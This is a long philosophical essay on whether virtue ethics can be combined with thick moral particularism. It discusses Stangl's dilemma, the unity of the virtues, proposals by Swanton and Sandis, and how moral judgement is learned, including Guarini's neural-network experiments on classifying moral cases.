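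Sandis's reply makes unity more believable as an account of how people think. A good driver adjusts to rain without reciting facts about friction, and Joan may likewise respond to the refugee's danger without thinking about compassion. But she must still be able to respond to the same considerations. If she would betray the refugee whenever her own safety was at stake, her honesty would be unreliable, whether or not she could state what she had overlooked.

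### Courageous wrongdoers and incompatible virtues

The most familiar drawback of accepting unity is that it seems to deny that bad people can be brave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a desperado whose courage lets him do far more wicked things than he could have done if he were timid. Philosophers also discuss a Nazi who faces danger calmly for his cause. Neither man is courageous if courage requires justice.

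Some philosophers accept that the Nazi has a virtue. Bailey reports that Linda Zagzebski thinks his courage makes him worse but brings him closer to moral excellence, because he would be better than a well-meaning coward if someone could redirect him to a good cause. Zagzebski compares him to a cellist who sounds worse when she first learns proper technique but will eventually play better than those who never learn it. Bailey answers that we don't have sufficient reason to call a trait a virtue now just because it could be put to good use. She admits that there is no decisive argument, but thinks the connection between virtue and excellence is more intuitive than the idea that the Nazi is brave.

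A thick particularist can reduce this problem by distinguishing the Nazi's acts from his character. She can say that his acts are courageous, and even that their courage makes them worse, but that he lacks the virtue of courage. On Stangl's account, a courageous person isn't moved to act courageously when courage is wrong-making. This fits the common reaction that there is something impressive about what the Nazi does, but it fits less well with the equally common reaction that there is something impressive about him.

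A. D. M. Walker's "Virtue and Character" (1989) raises a different difficulty by questioning the assumption that one person can have all the virtues. Bailey reports that Walker used an account of how people develop to argue that some virtues are ultimately incompatible. His point concerns what a person is like over a lifetime. Justice and kindness sometimes recommend different acts, but a person could have both virtues and still face that conflict. If Walker is right and mutual implication is also true, nobody can fully have any virtue, because each would require two that can't exist together.

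Bailey thinks many virtues seem incompatible when people have only partly learned them. Someone who is eager to be kind to his friends, but hasn't grasped that kindness can mean telling them a painful truth, may find honesty harder than a less kind person would. Once he understands kindness better, the conflict disappears. This is plausible for kindness and honesty, but it doesn't show that every conflict between virtues will disappear in the same way. The sensitivity version could still be true even if some conflicts remain, because a person can be alert to the demands of justice without having the whole character of a just person.

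Unity also changes how we should describe people who seem to have too much of a virtue. If a father is so generous to his friends that his children go without, we might say he is generous to a fault. On Watson's version, his generosity is incomplete, because he doesn't see what fairness to his children requires.

### Virtue by degrees

Gandhi seems to have controlled his sons' lives too much, but it would be odd to conclude from this that he lacked fortitude. Bailey answers that complete virtue is an ideal, and that people can deserve to be called brave or generous without reaching it. They need to be very reliable, but not perfect. She admits that nobody can say exactly how reliable they must be, but it is just as hard to say when someone becomes a good cook.

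Badhwar compares a person's character to a skein of wool in which most of the strands are red. The skein is "pretty red" even if it contains many black, white and green strands, and in the same way, someone who is kind in most important situations is pretty kind. Aristotle sometimes takes this relaxed view too. He says that a generous man occasionally gives too much and regrets it, and that a mild man tends to forgive too readily. According to Badhwar, Aristotle even allows that a virtuous man could commit fraud or adultery under great temptation without losing his virtue, as long as such acts don't become a pattern in his life.

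If virtue comes in degrees, some virtues may also be more closely connected than others. Bailey observes that we would be more surprised to find a kind person ungenerous than to find an honest person ungenerous. Kindness, generosity and compassion all involve attending to what other people need, so practising one helps with the others. Courage and temperance have less in common, though courage is close to fortitude and temperance to patience, and fortitude and patience both involve knowing how to wait. Even a single virtue can have parts that are only loosely connected. Someone who sends a large cheque to Oxfam every year is generous in one way but may be bad at noticing what his friends need.

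Virtue ethicists have a further reason to speak of degrees, because a similar problem arises about factual knowledge. If a virtue must always produce right conduct, a kind person seems to need medical knowledge as well as the other virtues. For example, a kind person who didn't know not to rub the skin of someone with hypothermia could do harm. Terence Irwin worries that this standard would require a virtuous person to be a doctor or a plumber. Bailey replies that some knowledge is central to a virtue and some is marginal, so ignorance of plumbing makes almost no difference to how kind someone is. The same reply makes the unity of the virtues less demanding, since blindness to justice damages a person's kindness more than blindness to good table manners does.

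For a thick particularist, however, imperfect virtue brings back part of the problem with motivation. Suppose Joan is honest and fairly compassionate, but has a blind spot about people she finds irritating. When an irritating neighbour needs her to keep a secret, she may not notice that the honesty of telling the truth now counts against it, and her own honesty will motivate her to tell it. This can happen wherever her other virtues have gaps. How often it happens depends on how often honesty changes valence.

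## Three attempts to keep both views

Stangl, Christine Swanton and Sandis have each tried to combine virtue ethics with the claim that an act can be worse for being just or kind. They disagree about what stays fixed if such features can count either for or against an act. None of them fully escapes Stangl's dilemma, because each can avoid the unattractive model of motivation only by accepting some unity of the virtues.

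| Proposal | What stays fixed | What can vary | Where it leaves the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stangl (2010) | Being vicious in some respect always counts against an act | Whether being virtuous in some respect counts for an act, against it or neither way | Removes part of the problem about motivation, but still needs some unity |
| Swanton (2021) | An act is right if it achieves, well enough, what the relevant virtues aim at | Whether an act's honesty, kindness or justice counts for it or against it | Can avoid the problem about motivation, but needs some unity to tell which virtues are relevant |
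| Sandis (2021) | Which traits are virtues | How any feature of an act counts | Avoids the problem about motivation and accepts a weak unity |

### Stangl's asymmetry between virtue and vice

In "Asymmetrical Virtue Particularism" (*Ethics*, 2010), published two years after her dilemma, Stangl argues that an act is right just insofar as it is overall virtuous. A virtuous feature, such as kindness, may help make an act right, help make it wrong, or make no difference, but a vicious feature, such as cruelty, always counts against it. So she accepts thick particularism about virtuous features and rejects it about vicious ones.

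As with Ross's duties, other considerations can outweigh a feature that always counts against an act. Suppose a doctor running to an emergency speaks rudely to a visitor who is blocking the corridor. On Stangl's account, her rudeness makes the act worse than clearing the corridor politely would have been, but she may still have acted rightly overall.

It isn't obvious why virtue and vice should differ in this way, but examples give the asymmetry some support. The case of the torturer's tender assistant makes it plausible that kindness can count against an act, whereas supposed cases of justified cruelty seem harsh rather than cruel.

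This difference may only reflect how people use words. We readily say "that was kind, but you shouldn't have done it", whereas we tend to stop calling an act "cruel" once we approve of it. If people used vice words only for acts they already thought bad in some way, vicious features would, by definition, always count against an act.

Loveless answers a similar objection to his own view by pointing out that people can recognise an act as unjust without first deciding that it is wrong. He borrows Anscombe's example of getting a court to condemn an innocent person. The same is true of cruelty if it involves something like enjoying the suffering one causes, since an observer can notice the enjoyment before judging the act. Rudeness is a harder case, because people who think the emergency justified the doctor's tone may deny that she was rude.

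Aristotle supports only half of the asymmetry. In a passage Sandis translates, Aristotle says that unjust, cowardly and intemperate acts have no mean, so nobody can do them to the right degree. This fits Stangl's claim about vice. But he adds that courage and temperance have no excess either. If nobody can be too courageous, it is hard to see how an act could be worse for being courageous.

Another argument for the asymmetry concerns what the virtues do for the people who have them. A just person habitually refuses to take part in injustice. Loveless objects that if injustice could sometimes count in favour of an act, this habit would stop her from recognising when it did, and her virtue would be a handicap. Stangl avoids this objection because, on her account, an aversion to injustice never turns a person away from a feature that makes an act better. This explains why a virtue ethicist would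 want vicious features to have a constant valence, but it doesn't prove that they have one.

The asymmetry also removes part of the problem about motivation. Joan's honesty includes an aversion to dishonest acts and an attraction to honest ones. The aversion can operate at every opportunity without drawing her towards anything bad. But the attraction is still a problem, because when the persecutor asks about the refugee, it will draw her towards telling him the truth unless she somehow registers that the honesty of doing so now counts against it.

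Stangl's argument about unity therefore still applies, although Joan's task is easier than it would be if vicious features varied too. If she sees that betraying the refugee would be callous, she knows that this counts against it, but she still has to be able to recognise callousness. Stangl may be content with this result, since Sandis reports that she is sympathetic to a weak unity of the virtues.

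However, if vices are constant, it is less clear why we need to say that virtues change valence. The assistant who comforts the torturer is callous towards the victim. On Stangl's account, this callousness always counts against what he does, so a follower of Ross can say that it outweighs his kindness. Stangl could reply that the assistant's tenderness is part of what makes the act callous. But then the callousness still counts against the act, and the tenderness only helps to produce it. A clearer example would be an act that is worse for being kind but isn't vicious in any respect.

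### Loveless's negative principles

Loveless makes a stronger claim about vice. He thinks each virtue supplies a principle that rules out acts contrary to it, so any unjust or intemperate act, for example, is wrong. An act is right if and only if nothing is wrong with it, so reading a book can be right even though it doesn't display any particular virtue. Loveless doesn't try to keep both theories, since he rejects thick particularism as well as the milder view that no exceptionless principles settle what is wrong. But his view shows how a virtue ethicist who starts from constant vices might end up with exceptionless rules.

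His view differs from Stangl's in the case of the doctor in the corridor. He says that if kindness is a virtue, acting rudely is wrong, whereas Stangl says only that rudeness counts against an act. So if the doctor was rude, his view implies that she acted wrongly, even if she had no time to be polite. He could avoid this verdict only by saying that speaking sharply in an emergency isn't rude.

One of his arguments starts from the idea that virtue is basic. People become virtuous or vicious by performing virtuous or vicious acts. Since vicious acts tend to make a person bad, he infers that the acts themselves are bad. To be good, a person also needs every virtue, and lacking just one can make them bad. He concludes that an act is wrong if it conflicts with even one virtue.

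The effects that vicious acts tend to have aren't enough to support this argument's verdict on each act. A doctor who is rude once, in an emergency, and apologises afterwards is hardly becoming a rude person. Her act may still be bad in one respect, but Stangl says that too.

Loveless also argues from how people acquire virtues. He imagines someone who believes that factory farms are cruel and that it is therefore wrong to buy their meat. She has accepted a principle, so she would refuse the meat however cheap or delicious it was. He thinks that anyone who becomes just must similarly learn to refuse unjust acts because they are unjust, without reconsidering the matter each time.

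This is a believable account of how a just person thinks. But a policy of always refusing can be sensible even if breaking it would occasionally be harmless. Someone who has given up smoking does well to refuse every cigarette, although a single one might do her no harm. How a just person thinks is therefore some evidence for exceptionless principles, but doesn't settle whether they are true.

The two views also disagree about cases where every option seems vicious in some respect. Suppose a manager has carelessly promised two employees the same week off, and only one can go. If breaking either promise would be unfair, the stricter view implies that everything she can do is wrong, while Stangl can say that one option is right despite being unfair. Loveless doubts that anyone has shown such conflicts exist, and thinks they would not be a special problem for his principles if they did.

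Applying these principles also takes judgement. If lying to the persecutor is dishonest, the principle "dishonest acts are wrong" implies that the lie is wrong, and most people would reject that conclusion. If it isn't dishonest, Joan must be able to tell this lie from a dishonest one, and the principle doesn't help her do that.

### Swanton's targets and rules

Many virtue ethicists, including Hursthouse, say that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Swanton rejects this formula in her book *Target Centred Virtue Ethics* (2021). She says that each virtue has a target, or aim, and that hitting the targets of the relevant virtues makes an act right.

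According to Miller's review, *Target Centred Virtue Ethics*, Swanton understands hitting a target much as Aristotle understands the mean. A generous gift, for example, has to be given to the right person, at the right time, to the right extent, in the right manner and for the right reasons. The targets concern four things that matter morally: value, status, bonds between people, and the good of an individual. People can respond well to these in many ways, including love, respect, appreciation and creativity. Comforting a friend and respecting a stranger's privacy can therefore both hit the target of some virtue, although they have little in common.

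Swanton holds that an act is right if and only if it is overall virtuous, meaning that it hits the targets of the relevant virtues "to a sufficient extent", even if it hits none perfectly. In her 2003 book she had set a higher standard, counting only the best act as overall virtuous.

Loveless gives good reasons for lowering the standard. Someone with a spare evening could usually do something more admirable than watch television, such as volunteering, but it seems wrong to conclude that she should almost never watch it. A temperate person may have a couple of drinks, though the situation hardly ever positively favours having them. A tenant who pays his rent today acts rightly, though paying it tomorrow would not have been wrong. Swanton's newer formula can allow all of this, because more than one act may be good enough.

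An act can also be right without hitting the target of every virtue. Miller's example is lying to a Nazi at the door, which on Swanton's view can be right although it isn't honest. But the lie could be right because honesty matters less than protecting the person in hiding, without honesty changing valence.

In *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics*, a chapter of the same book, Swanton argues that critics of Dancy's particularism are hard to answer until someone applies it to a suitable theory of how to act. Many critics complain that it leaves ethics without any code. She answers that Hursthouse's v-rules, such as "do what is honest", can encode reasons drawn from the virtues even though those reasons can change valence. Miller explains that she treats these as default reasons, which apply "for the most part".

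A virtue ethicist can accept both Swanton's claim that ethics is codifiable and McDowell's claim that it isn't, because they mean different things by a code. McDowell denied that anyone could write down a code that settles what to do. Swanton does not claim that v-rules do that, and her code is closer to a list of the reasons people should look out for.

Such a rule can still teach people what to look for. Suppose a new employee is told to do what is honest. She can learn to ask whether a proposed act is honest, whereas she has no similar reason to ask about the colour of her shoelaces. If someone wants her to hide an error, she can also expect an explanation of why honesty doesn't count in favour of admitting it. She can't infer, however, that honesty will always be a reason for what she does.

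Kuusela, in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, defends a related idea against Stangl's earlier criticisms. He argues that people can derive moral principles from particular cases, real or imaginary, and that these principles can create general presumptions. If v-rules work this way, they are more than summaries of past experience. The employee can presume that honesty counts in favour of an act until she finds something specific that shows otherwise.

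But a presumption is of limited use to someone who can't recognise what defeats it. Loveless compares default principles with the statement that knives can cut, which is true in general even though some defective knives can't. Swanton's default reasons can not only fail, as a blunt knife does, but also count in the opposite direction. The employee therefore has to notice both when honesty has stopped being a reason for an act and when it has become a reason against it, and the rule "do what is honest" doesn't help her do either.

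Combining Swanton's account of targets with changes of valence raises a deeper difficulty. If hitting the target of kindness requires being kind to the right person at the right time, the assistant who comforts the torturer misses it. His act may seem kind, but it lacks the feature that Swanton says makes acts right, so it can't show that this feature sometimes makes acts wrong. If instead any act that comforts someone hits the target, then his does, and its kindness could count against it. But then we need a further explanation of why hitting the target makes other acts right.

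The choice of target also affects motivation. Swanton says that a person who aspires to virtue mainly wants to attain the targets of the virtues, and only secondarily wants to cultivate virtue in herself. If the target of honesty is simply to tell the truth, Joan's aim will incline her to tell the persecutor where the refugee is, but it won't if the target is to tell the truth to the right people in the right circumstances. A fuller description of the target makes her motives more reliable, but leaves fewer cases in which honesty could count against an act.

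Swanton can keep the simple description of the target by relying on the word "relevant" in her formula. She could say that telling the persecutor the truth hits the target of honesty, but that the relevant virtues in this situation are compassion and justice. Joan would then need to understand compassion and justice to know when honesty was relevant, which is the sensitivity to other virtues that Stangl argues Joan must have.

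Loveless thinks Swanton's use of holism leads to a contradiction. He imagines an act that is vicious in one respect and virtuous in none, which he takes to be overall vicious and therefore wrong. If holism is true, the vicious feature might count in the act's favour, and the act might then be right as well as wrong. But a holist needn't accept that such an act is overall vicious. That depends on whether the vicious feature counts against the act, and Loveless has assumed that it does. Stangl's asymmetry would rule out his example, which gives Swanton a reason to adopt the asymmetry.

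Swanton does distinguish virtue from vice in another way, by holding that vices have no targets. On her view, an act is wrong when it misses the target of a relevant virtue badly enough. Miller asks why vices shouldn't have targets too, since a dishonest person can cheat more or less skilfully, at a better or worse time. This objection may not worry Swanton, because skill in cheating doesn't explain why cheating is wrong.

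Miller's stronger objection uses an example from Julia Driver. Bob is dying of kidney disease, and only his brother Roger can save him, by donating a kidney. The donation would not reduce Roger's quality of life. If Roger refuses, he seems to fail seriously in generosity, yet many people would call his refusal bad but not wrong. Swanton therefore needs to say how serious a failure must be to make an act wrong, which v-rules do not specify.

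### Sandis on traits and acts

Sandis thinks that "don't lie" and "always do the kind thing" are poor guides, but that "be honest" and "be kind" are good ones. He reasons that "be kind" needn't mean "always act kindly". It can mean that one should have the trait of kindness, a settled part of a person's character that doesn't change with the situation. He points out that Dancy's arguments and examples all concern acts, so they don't rule out general truths about what sort of person to be. A philosopher can therefore be a particularist about acts and a generalist about traits.

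Sandis supports this separation of traits from acts by comparing honesty to the fragility of a glass, which is still fragile even if it lands on a pillow and doesn't break. He adds that an honest person acts from honesty when the situation requires it but never acts from dishonesty, even when she lies.

But an honest person, unlike a falling glass, has to recognise what kind of situation she is in. The comparison shows that Joan can remain honest when she lies to the persecutor, but it does not explain how she knows that she should lie to him and tell her colleague the truth.

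The story of the Prodigal Son is more useful here than as an example of justice making an act worse. The father can be a just man without defending his feast for one son as just. Sandis suggests that what people do out of love may sometimes lie beyond the concerns of justice. But he doesn't think love excuses everything, and gives the example of a policeman in a Bruce Springsteen song who ignores his brother's crimes out of loyalty. On this view, a just person doesn't have to think about justice in every relationship, but does have to notice when it matters.

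Sandis then rejects the way Swanton and Stangl describe cases in which an act is worse for being just. They say that a virtuous feature of the act counts against it. He replies that a virtuous feature is good by definition, so we shouldn't call the act's justice a virtue in such a case. The act may still be worse for being just, but justice as a feature of an act isn't the same as justice as a character trait.

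He gives the example of raisins that would have improved a cake but may spoil a pizza. They are still good raisins, and their goodness isn't what spoils the pizza. Similarly, an act's justice may make it worse in an unusual case, although justice remains a virtue in the people who have it.

One could object that this only changes the meaning of a word. Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, observes that people ordinarily apply "virtue" and "vice" both to lasting traits and to particular acts, desires and feelings. For example, we call both a woman and something she did brave. The distinction Sandis draws between traits and acts is therefore already part of ordinary usage, but he restricts that usage when he says that a brave act does not display a virtue if its bravery counts against it.

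This restriction doesn't solve Stangl's problem by itself. She asks what moves a person with the virtue of courage when an act's courage makes it worse, and that question arises whether or not we call that feature of the act a virtue. Sandis gives the answer Stangl had already suggested, that courage moves a person only when it is appropriate. This answer leads to her argument about unity, whose conclusion he accepts in a weak form.

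His proposal therefore answers Stangl's practical worry about encouraging virtue. If honesty is the disposition to tell the truth when the situation calls for it, nobody acts wrongly because of honesty itself. A person who tells the persecutor where the refugee is hiding is not fully honest in this sense. But people must then know when to tell the truth in order to follow the advice "be honest", and that is much of what they wanted to learn from it.

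It also becomes harder to say why some traits are virtues and others aren't. Dancy thinks a display can sometimes be better for being lewd. If so, someone could be disposed to be lewd only when the situation calls for it. This disposition would never lead him to act wrongly, but Sandis says lewdness is always a vice. To explain why honesty is different, Sandis has to say something about how honesty and lewdness usually count for or against an act.

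He can do this because he accepts that if something is a lie, that tends to count against saying it. He also says that a world in which everyone was honest could not be full of lies. These claims make "be honest" more informative, but they are default claims about acts, which hold generally but allow exceptions. His generalism about traits therefore depends partly on general claims about acts.

### Chappell's reply

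In *Virtue and Particularity*, Sandis and Chappell (2021) debated this proposal at a joint conference of the Aristotelian Society and the Mind Association. In her reply, "To Live Outside the Law You Must Be Honest", Chappell criticises Dancy's particularism, applies the same criticisms to Sandis's version, and offers her own account of acts, dispositions and the dispute about principles. She also raises a puzzle about what it means to say that someone has a virtue.

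Her earlier work helps explain why a particularism confined to acts would not satisfy her. In her review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) insists that particularism must amount to more than the platitude that circumstances matter. In a passage Sandis quotes, she accepts that a feature can change valence but argues that this leaves room for useful rules. She thinks people can learn these rules, which explain why most acts are right or wrong and can guide action in some new cases.

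Sandis replies that he doesn't see how a rule could explain why an act is wrong, unless people cite it simply to show how they use words such as "right" and "wrong". But Chappell claims only that the rules cover most acts, so a few reversals don't refute her claim. Sandis himself comes close to accepting such a rule when he says that lies tend to be worse for being lies.

Chappell's view that keeping certain rules may be part of being just raises a further difficulty. Sandis is sympathetic to this idea as long as it concerns traits. But if keeping a rule against torture is part of being just, then "be just" includes a general claim about acts.

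He could answer by distinguishing what a person does, such as lying, from her doing it from a particular motive, such as dishonesty. He can then say that no general principle forbids lying, although an honest person never acts from dishonesty. This is consistent, but it brings him close to Stangl's view that vice always counts against an act. It is less clear that this answer works for torture, because what makes torture wrong isn't mainly the torturer's motive.

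Chappell has also complained about McDowell's "lofty refusal to tell us anything much about right and wrong". Sandis quotes this complaint and hopes that his own view avoids it. But he also says that virtue ethics shouldn't prescribe acts at all. He thinks it should describe what sort of people we should be, and so help people think for themselves. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair will get little direct help from this, though she may get some from imagining what a more honest and more compassionate version of herself would notice.

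### Whether the virtues vary between people

All three proposals assume that honesty and kindness are virtues for everyone. A more radical particularist could say that the same trait is a virtue in one person, or in one set of circumstances, but not in another. Sandis mentions this possibility without adopting it. His example is Richard Pryor, whose gifts as a comedian may have been inseparable from some of his vices. If the virtues aren't unified, there might be virtues that only some people should have.

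Sandis is cautious about such examples. Military training can develop traits that help soldiers in a war zone but stop them from living well afterwards. He says we shouldn't assume these traits are virtues, since a vice can look like a virtue in extreme conditions.

Heather Battaly defends variation more directly, in a debate about epistemic virtues, the traits of a good thinker or inquirer. According to Tanesini's *Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory* (2025), Battaly criticises accounts that define these virtues by the good they would do in ideal conditions. Open-mindedness helps people learn when most of what they hear is honest, but some people might do better to be closed-minded where misinformation is common. Battaly concludes that a trait can be a virtue in some contexts and a vice, or at least not a virtue, in others.

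She even suggests that fanaticism can be a virtue in people fighting oppression, if they have the right aims and their fanaticism does more good than harm, or at least as little harm as possible. Robin Dillon has made a similar case for arrogance. Philosophers have defined vanity partly as an excessive concern with what others think of oneself. Nancy Daukas objects that people who face prejudice may need to watch closely how others see them to stay safe, so the same behaviour need not be a fault in them.

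Tanesini argues that particularism about acts explains the examples better than this variation in the virtues does, and she cites Sandis for the idea. If an open-minded woman refuses to engage with a piece of propaganda, for instance, we can say that she has recognised a case in which listening isn't right, without saying that open-mindedness has stopped being a virtue for her. The same reply works for Daukas's example, since someone can watch how others see her when her safety depends on it without being vain.

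Tanesini thinks this explanation fits the examples better, and it also lets philosophers keep a traditional account of the virtues. It is less persuasive for fanaticism, because someone who could act fanatically only when the situation called for it would hardly be a fanatic. If fanaticism does some people good, we may have to call it a useful vice, as Sandis does with the traits of soldiers.

Variation between people would in any case do little to solve Stangl's dilemma. Joan may face her colleague in the morning and the persecutor in the evening. Her character doesn't change in between, so it doesn't help to say that honesty is a virtue at work but not at her front door. She needs a single trait that responds differently to the two situations.

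Variation also requires a standard for deciding when a trait is a virtue. Battaly judges traits partly by their effects, and Tanesini accepts this kind of account for the sake of argument, though she rejects it elsewhere. A virtue ethicist can't judge traits by their effects alone, because virtue would then depend on good consequences and would no longer be basic.

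## How moral judgement is learned and taught

Every attempt to combine virtue ethics with thick particularism relies on people who can tell when an act's honesty or kindness counts in its favour. Children aren't born with this ability, and their parents and teachers can discuss only a limited number of cases with them. Philosophers disagree about what a child must learn from those cases to judge new ones well, particularly whether she must learn principles.

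### Learning from a limited number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise this problem in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). A child hears adults call some acts right and others wrong, and eventually she uses these words correctly about acts nobody has discussed with her. They argue that she must have grasped a pattern linking the rightness of acts to features she could describe without evaluating them. Without such a pattern, she could learn nothing about new acts from the earlier examples, and would use the words correctly only by luck. They conclude that particularists who deny that such patterns exist can't explain how anyone learns the difference between right and wrong.

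To illustrate how much depends on the pattern, suppose that only ten features ever matter morally and that each is either present or absent in a given case.

| How the features contribute | What the learner has to find out | How many things that is |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature always counts the same way and to the same extent | One weight for each feature | 10 |
| Each pair of features can also make a difference of its own | 10 weights for the features and 45 for the pairs | 55 |
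| Any combination may matter in a way unrelated to the others | A separate verdict on every combination | 1,024 |

Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. If each feature has a fixed weight, a learner could work out all ten weights from ten well-chosen cases, as long as someone told her how strongly the reasons overall favoured or opposed each act. But if any combination may matter in its own way, she could know the verdicts on 1,000 combinations and still have no idea about the other 24. Real situations have far more than ten features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations.

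Dancy thinks that when a feature counts differently in two cases, some other difference between them explains why. He doesn't say that morality is as disorderly as the last row. If it were, nobody could learn it. Even the middle row allows a feature to count differently in different cases. Kindness might count in favour of an act on its own but against it when combined with helping a torturer, and a list of 55 numbers would be enough to specify exactly when the change happens. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept such changes too.

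On McDowell's view, kind acts do have something in common, namely that they are kind, but only someone who shares the concerns of kind people can grasp this pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that a child has only faces, words and movements to go on, so something about these must guide her. That seems right, but whatever guides her may be too complicated for anyone to state. Their argument therefore gives good reason to think that moral judgement is orderly, but less reason to think that people judge by principles they could write down.

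Dancy replied to this challenge in "Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?" (1999). He suggested, among other things, that people may learn from prototypes, or central examples, and judge a new case by how closely it resembles them. Kraft (2006), in *Virtuous Particularism*, applies this idea to the life of St Francis of Assisi. As a young man, Francis was selling cloth in a market when a beggar asked him for alms. He was busy with a customer, but afterwards he abandoned his cloth and went looking for the beggar. Someone who wants to follow his example might conclude that she should leave her work whenever she could do some good, that she should care less about her goods, or that she should help people who have already asked her. The story doesn't settle which of these matters, so a learner needs another way to tell which features of a prototype are important.

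Dancy also pointed to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program gives the right answers to a set of examples, without anyone writing a rule for classifying them. If a network could learn from some moral cases and then classify new ones correctly, it might show that moral learning is possible without moral principles.

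### Guarini's experiments

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built networks to test this suggestion. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early version that learned from 22 simple cases. Guarini labelled a case in which Jack saves innocent lives by killing Jill as permissible, and one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money as impermissible. *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006) concludes that a network might classify cases in a non-trivial way without moral principles, but that reclassifying them is more of a problem. People reclassify a case when they change their minds about it, often because someone has compared it with another case.

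Guarini's later work concentrates on such comparisons. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes a network that learned from 59 cases and then classified 267 others. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may add any of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units that build up a representation of the case, 24 units that serve as a working memory of what it has processed so far, and one output unit that gives the verdict.

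Some of the cases come from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compares disconnecting yourself with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people think at first that you may disconnect yourself, because that only lets the violinist die, but that abortion is wrong because it kills. Thomson's comparison has led some of them to change their minds about abortion. Guarini trained the network to give their original verdicts to understand how two cases can seem alike to someone who judges them differently.

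In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) examined how a neural network represented cases after he had trained it to classify them as morally permissible or impermissible. The network had 24 hidden units, so he treated each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space and measured the distances between points. In one case, which resembles a very difficult pregnancy after rape, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this case as impermissible, as it had been trained to do, but surprisingly the point for the case lay nearer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

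Guarini thinks the best explanation is that, in the network, killing always counts towards impermissibility and escaping an imposed burden always counts towards permissibility. In the hidden units the burden has more influence, so the case lies near the permissible ones. In the connections from there to the output, killing has more influence, so the verdict is impermissible. He found further support by changing the descriptions. When the input was only that Jill kills Jack, the network classified the case as impermissible. When he replaced the word for killing with a meaningless blank and left in the escape from the burden, the network classified it as permissible.

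He concludes that the network is described well by contributory standards, which are principles that specify whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much. A feature's strength can depend on other features. For example, planning a killing in detail makes it worse in a bank robbery, but might make it less bad in a war of self-defence, by keeping it within limits. The standards are only implicit in the network's connections, and the network can't give reasons for its verdicts.

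The experiment shows less about particularism than this conclusion suggests. Guarini chose the verdicts himself, and he classed all 37 cases of killing to escape a burden as impermissible and all 37 cases of allowing someone to die to escape one as permissible. A network trained on these verdicts could be expected to treat killing as counting against an act. A thick particularist could train a network on different cases, in which kindness sometimes made an act worse, and see what it learned. The test with the bare killing is also less independent of the training than it looks, because Guarini trained the network to classify each case while the phrases were still coming in, and every description begins by stating who did what to whom.

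His argument is most effective against an extreme holism that treats killing to escape a burden as an indivisible whole whose parts contribute nothing separately, but Dancy's holism is more moderate. Dancy could also accept that contributory standards describe the network while denying that the network uses them, just as an equation can describe how a cyclist keeps her balance even if she has never seen it. The descriptions given to the network also contain little beyond what matters in each situation, so its training leaves out a large part of what a child has to learn, which is to notice what matters.

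The idea that a standard might be too complicated to use is more helpful for understanding human learning. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He suspects that a principle that filled one volume of an encyclopaedia would be too long, though a computer might be able to use it. A pattern could therefore meet Jackson, Pettit and Smith's requirement and still be useless to a parent explaining to a child what she did wrong.

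These are early experiments with very small networks. The later *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko 2016) compares two networks that classify moral situations. The order in which information arrives affects only one of them, and that network was better at learning and coped better with noisy input. Guarini and Benko suggest that the same processes may produce both these advantages and the sensitivity to order, which looks like a defect. This is relevant to how a learner's judgement develops, but it doesn't settle whether she needs principles.

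### Teaching honesty without teaching everything first

Stangl's dilemma has a counterpart for teachers. Suppose Joan wants her six-year-old daughter to become honest. Joan could praise her for telling the truth and scold her for lying until truthfulness became a habit. If thick particularists are right, this habit would sometimes draw the girl to an act that was worse because it was honest. Joan could instead try to teach her daughter to be moved by honesty only when it counts in favour of an act. But then the girl would need some understanding of compassion, justice and loyalty, and each of these seems to require understanding the others, so it is hard to see where Joan could begin.

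The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because Joan can teach the virtues together, just as children learn vocabulary and grammar together although each depends on the other. On Stangl's argument, an honest person also needs to be sensitive to other virtues only where they bear on honesty, and in a six-year-old's life they seldom conflict with it. Joan can explain such cases as they come up, such as when the girl has to thank her grandmother for an ugly jumper or keep quiet about a surprise party. Until her daughter understands more, adults can keep her out of situations where a simple habit of truthfulness would do serious harm, for example by not telling her that a refugee is hiding in the house.

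Hooker thinks particularists have no adequate account of how children learn morality. Parents say "lying is bad", he points out, not "lying is bad on this particular occasion". Children are also glad to have rules, because they want to know what will anger the bigger people around them. Telling them that any fact might matter, depending on the circumstances, would be little help. They hope that fairly few facts matter, and they want to know when those facts matter.

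Ross thought that people recognise that keeping a particular promise is right before they grasp any principle about promises. He compared this with learning arithmetic, where a child sees that two matches and two matches make four, sees the same with balls on a wire, and finally understands that two and two must always make four. Hooker replies that nearly everyone now learns the rule first. He grants that a person can consistently believe that a promise matters in one case without believing that promises always matter, but this doesn't show that anyone learns about the single case first.

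Hooker is probably right about what parents say, but a child who can repeat "lying is bad" may not know what lying is. She has to learn that mistakes and fairy tales aren't lies, and that someone can deceive with a true statement. She learns this from cases, and the rule helps her see what they have in common. So children seem to learn rules and cases together, and which comes first is weak evidence about whether an adult's judgement depends on rules.

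A harder question for particularists is what the teaching aims at. In "Particularism and Moral Education" (2005), David Bakhurst defends particularists and considers the complaint that Dancy lacks a substantial account of moral competence. Dancy says little more than that a competent person can get things right case by case, which is true but doesn't help anyone to teach. A particularist who wants to guide parents therefore has to say more about what a morally competent person notices and cares about.

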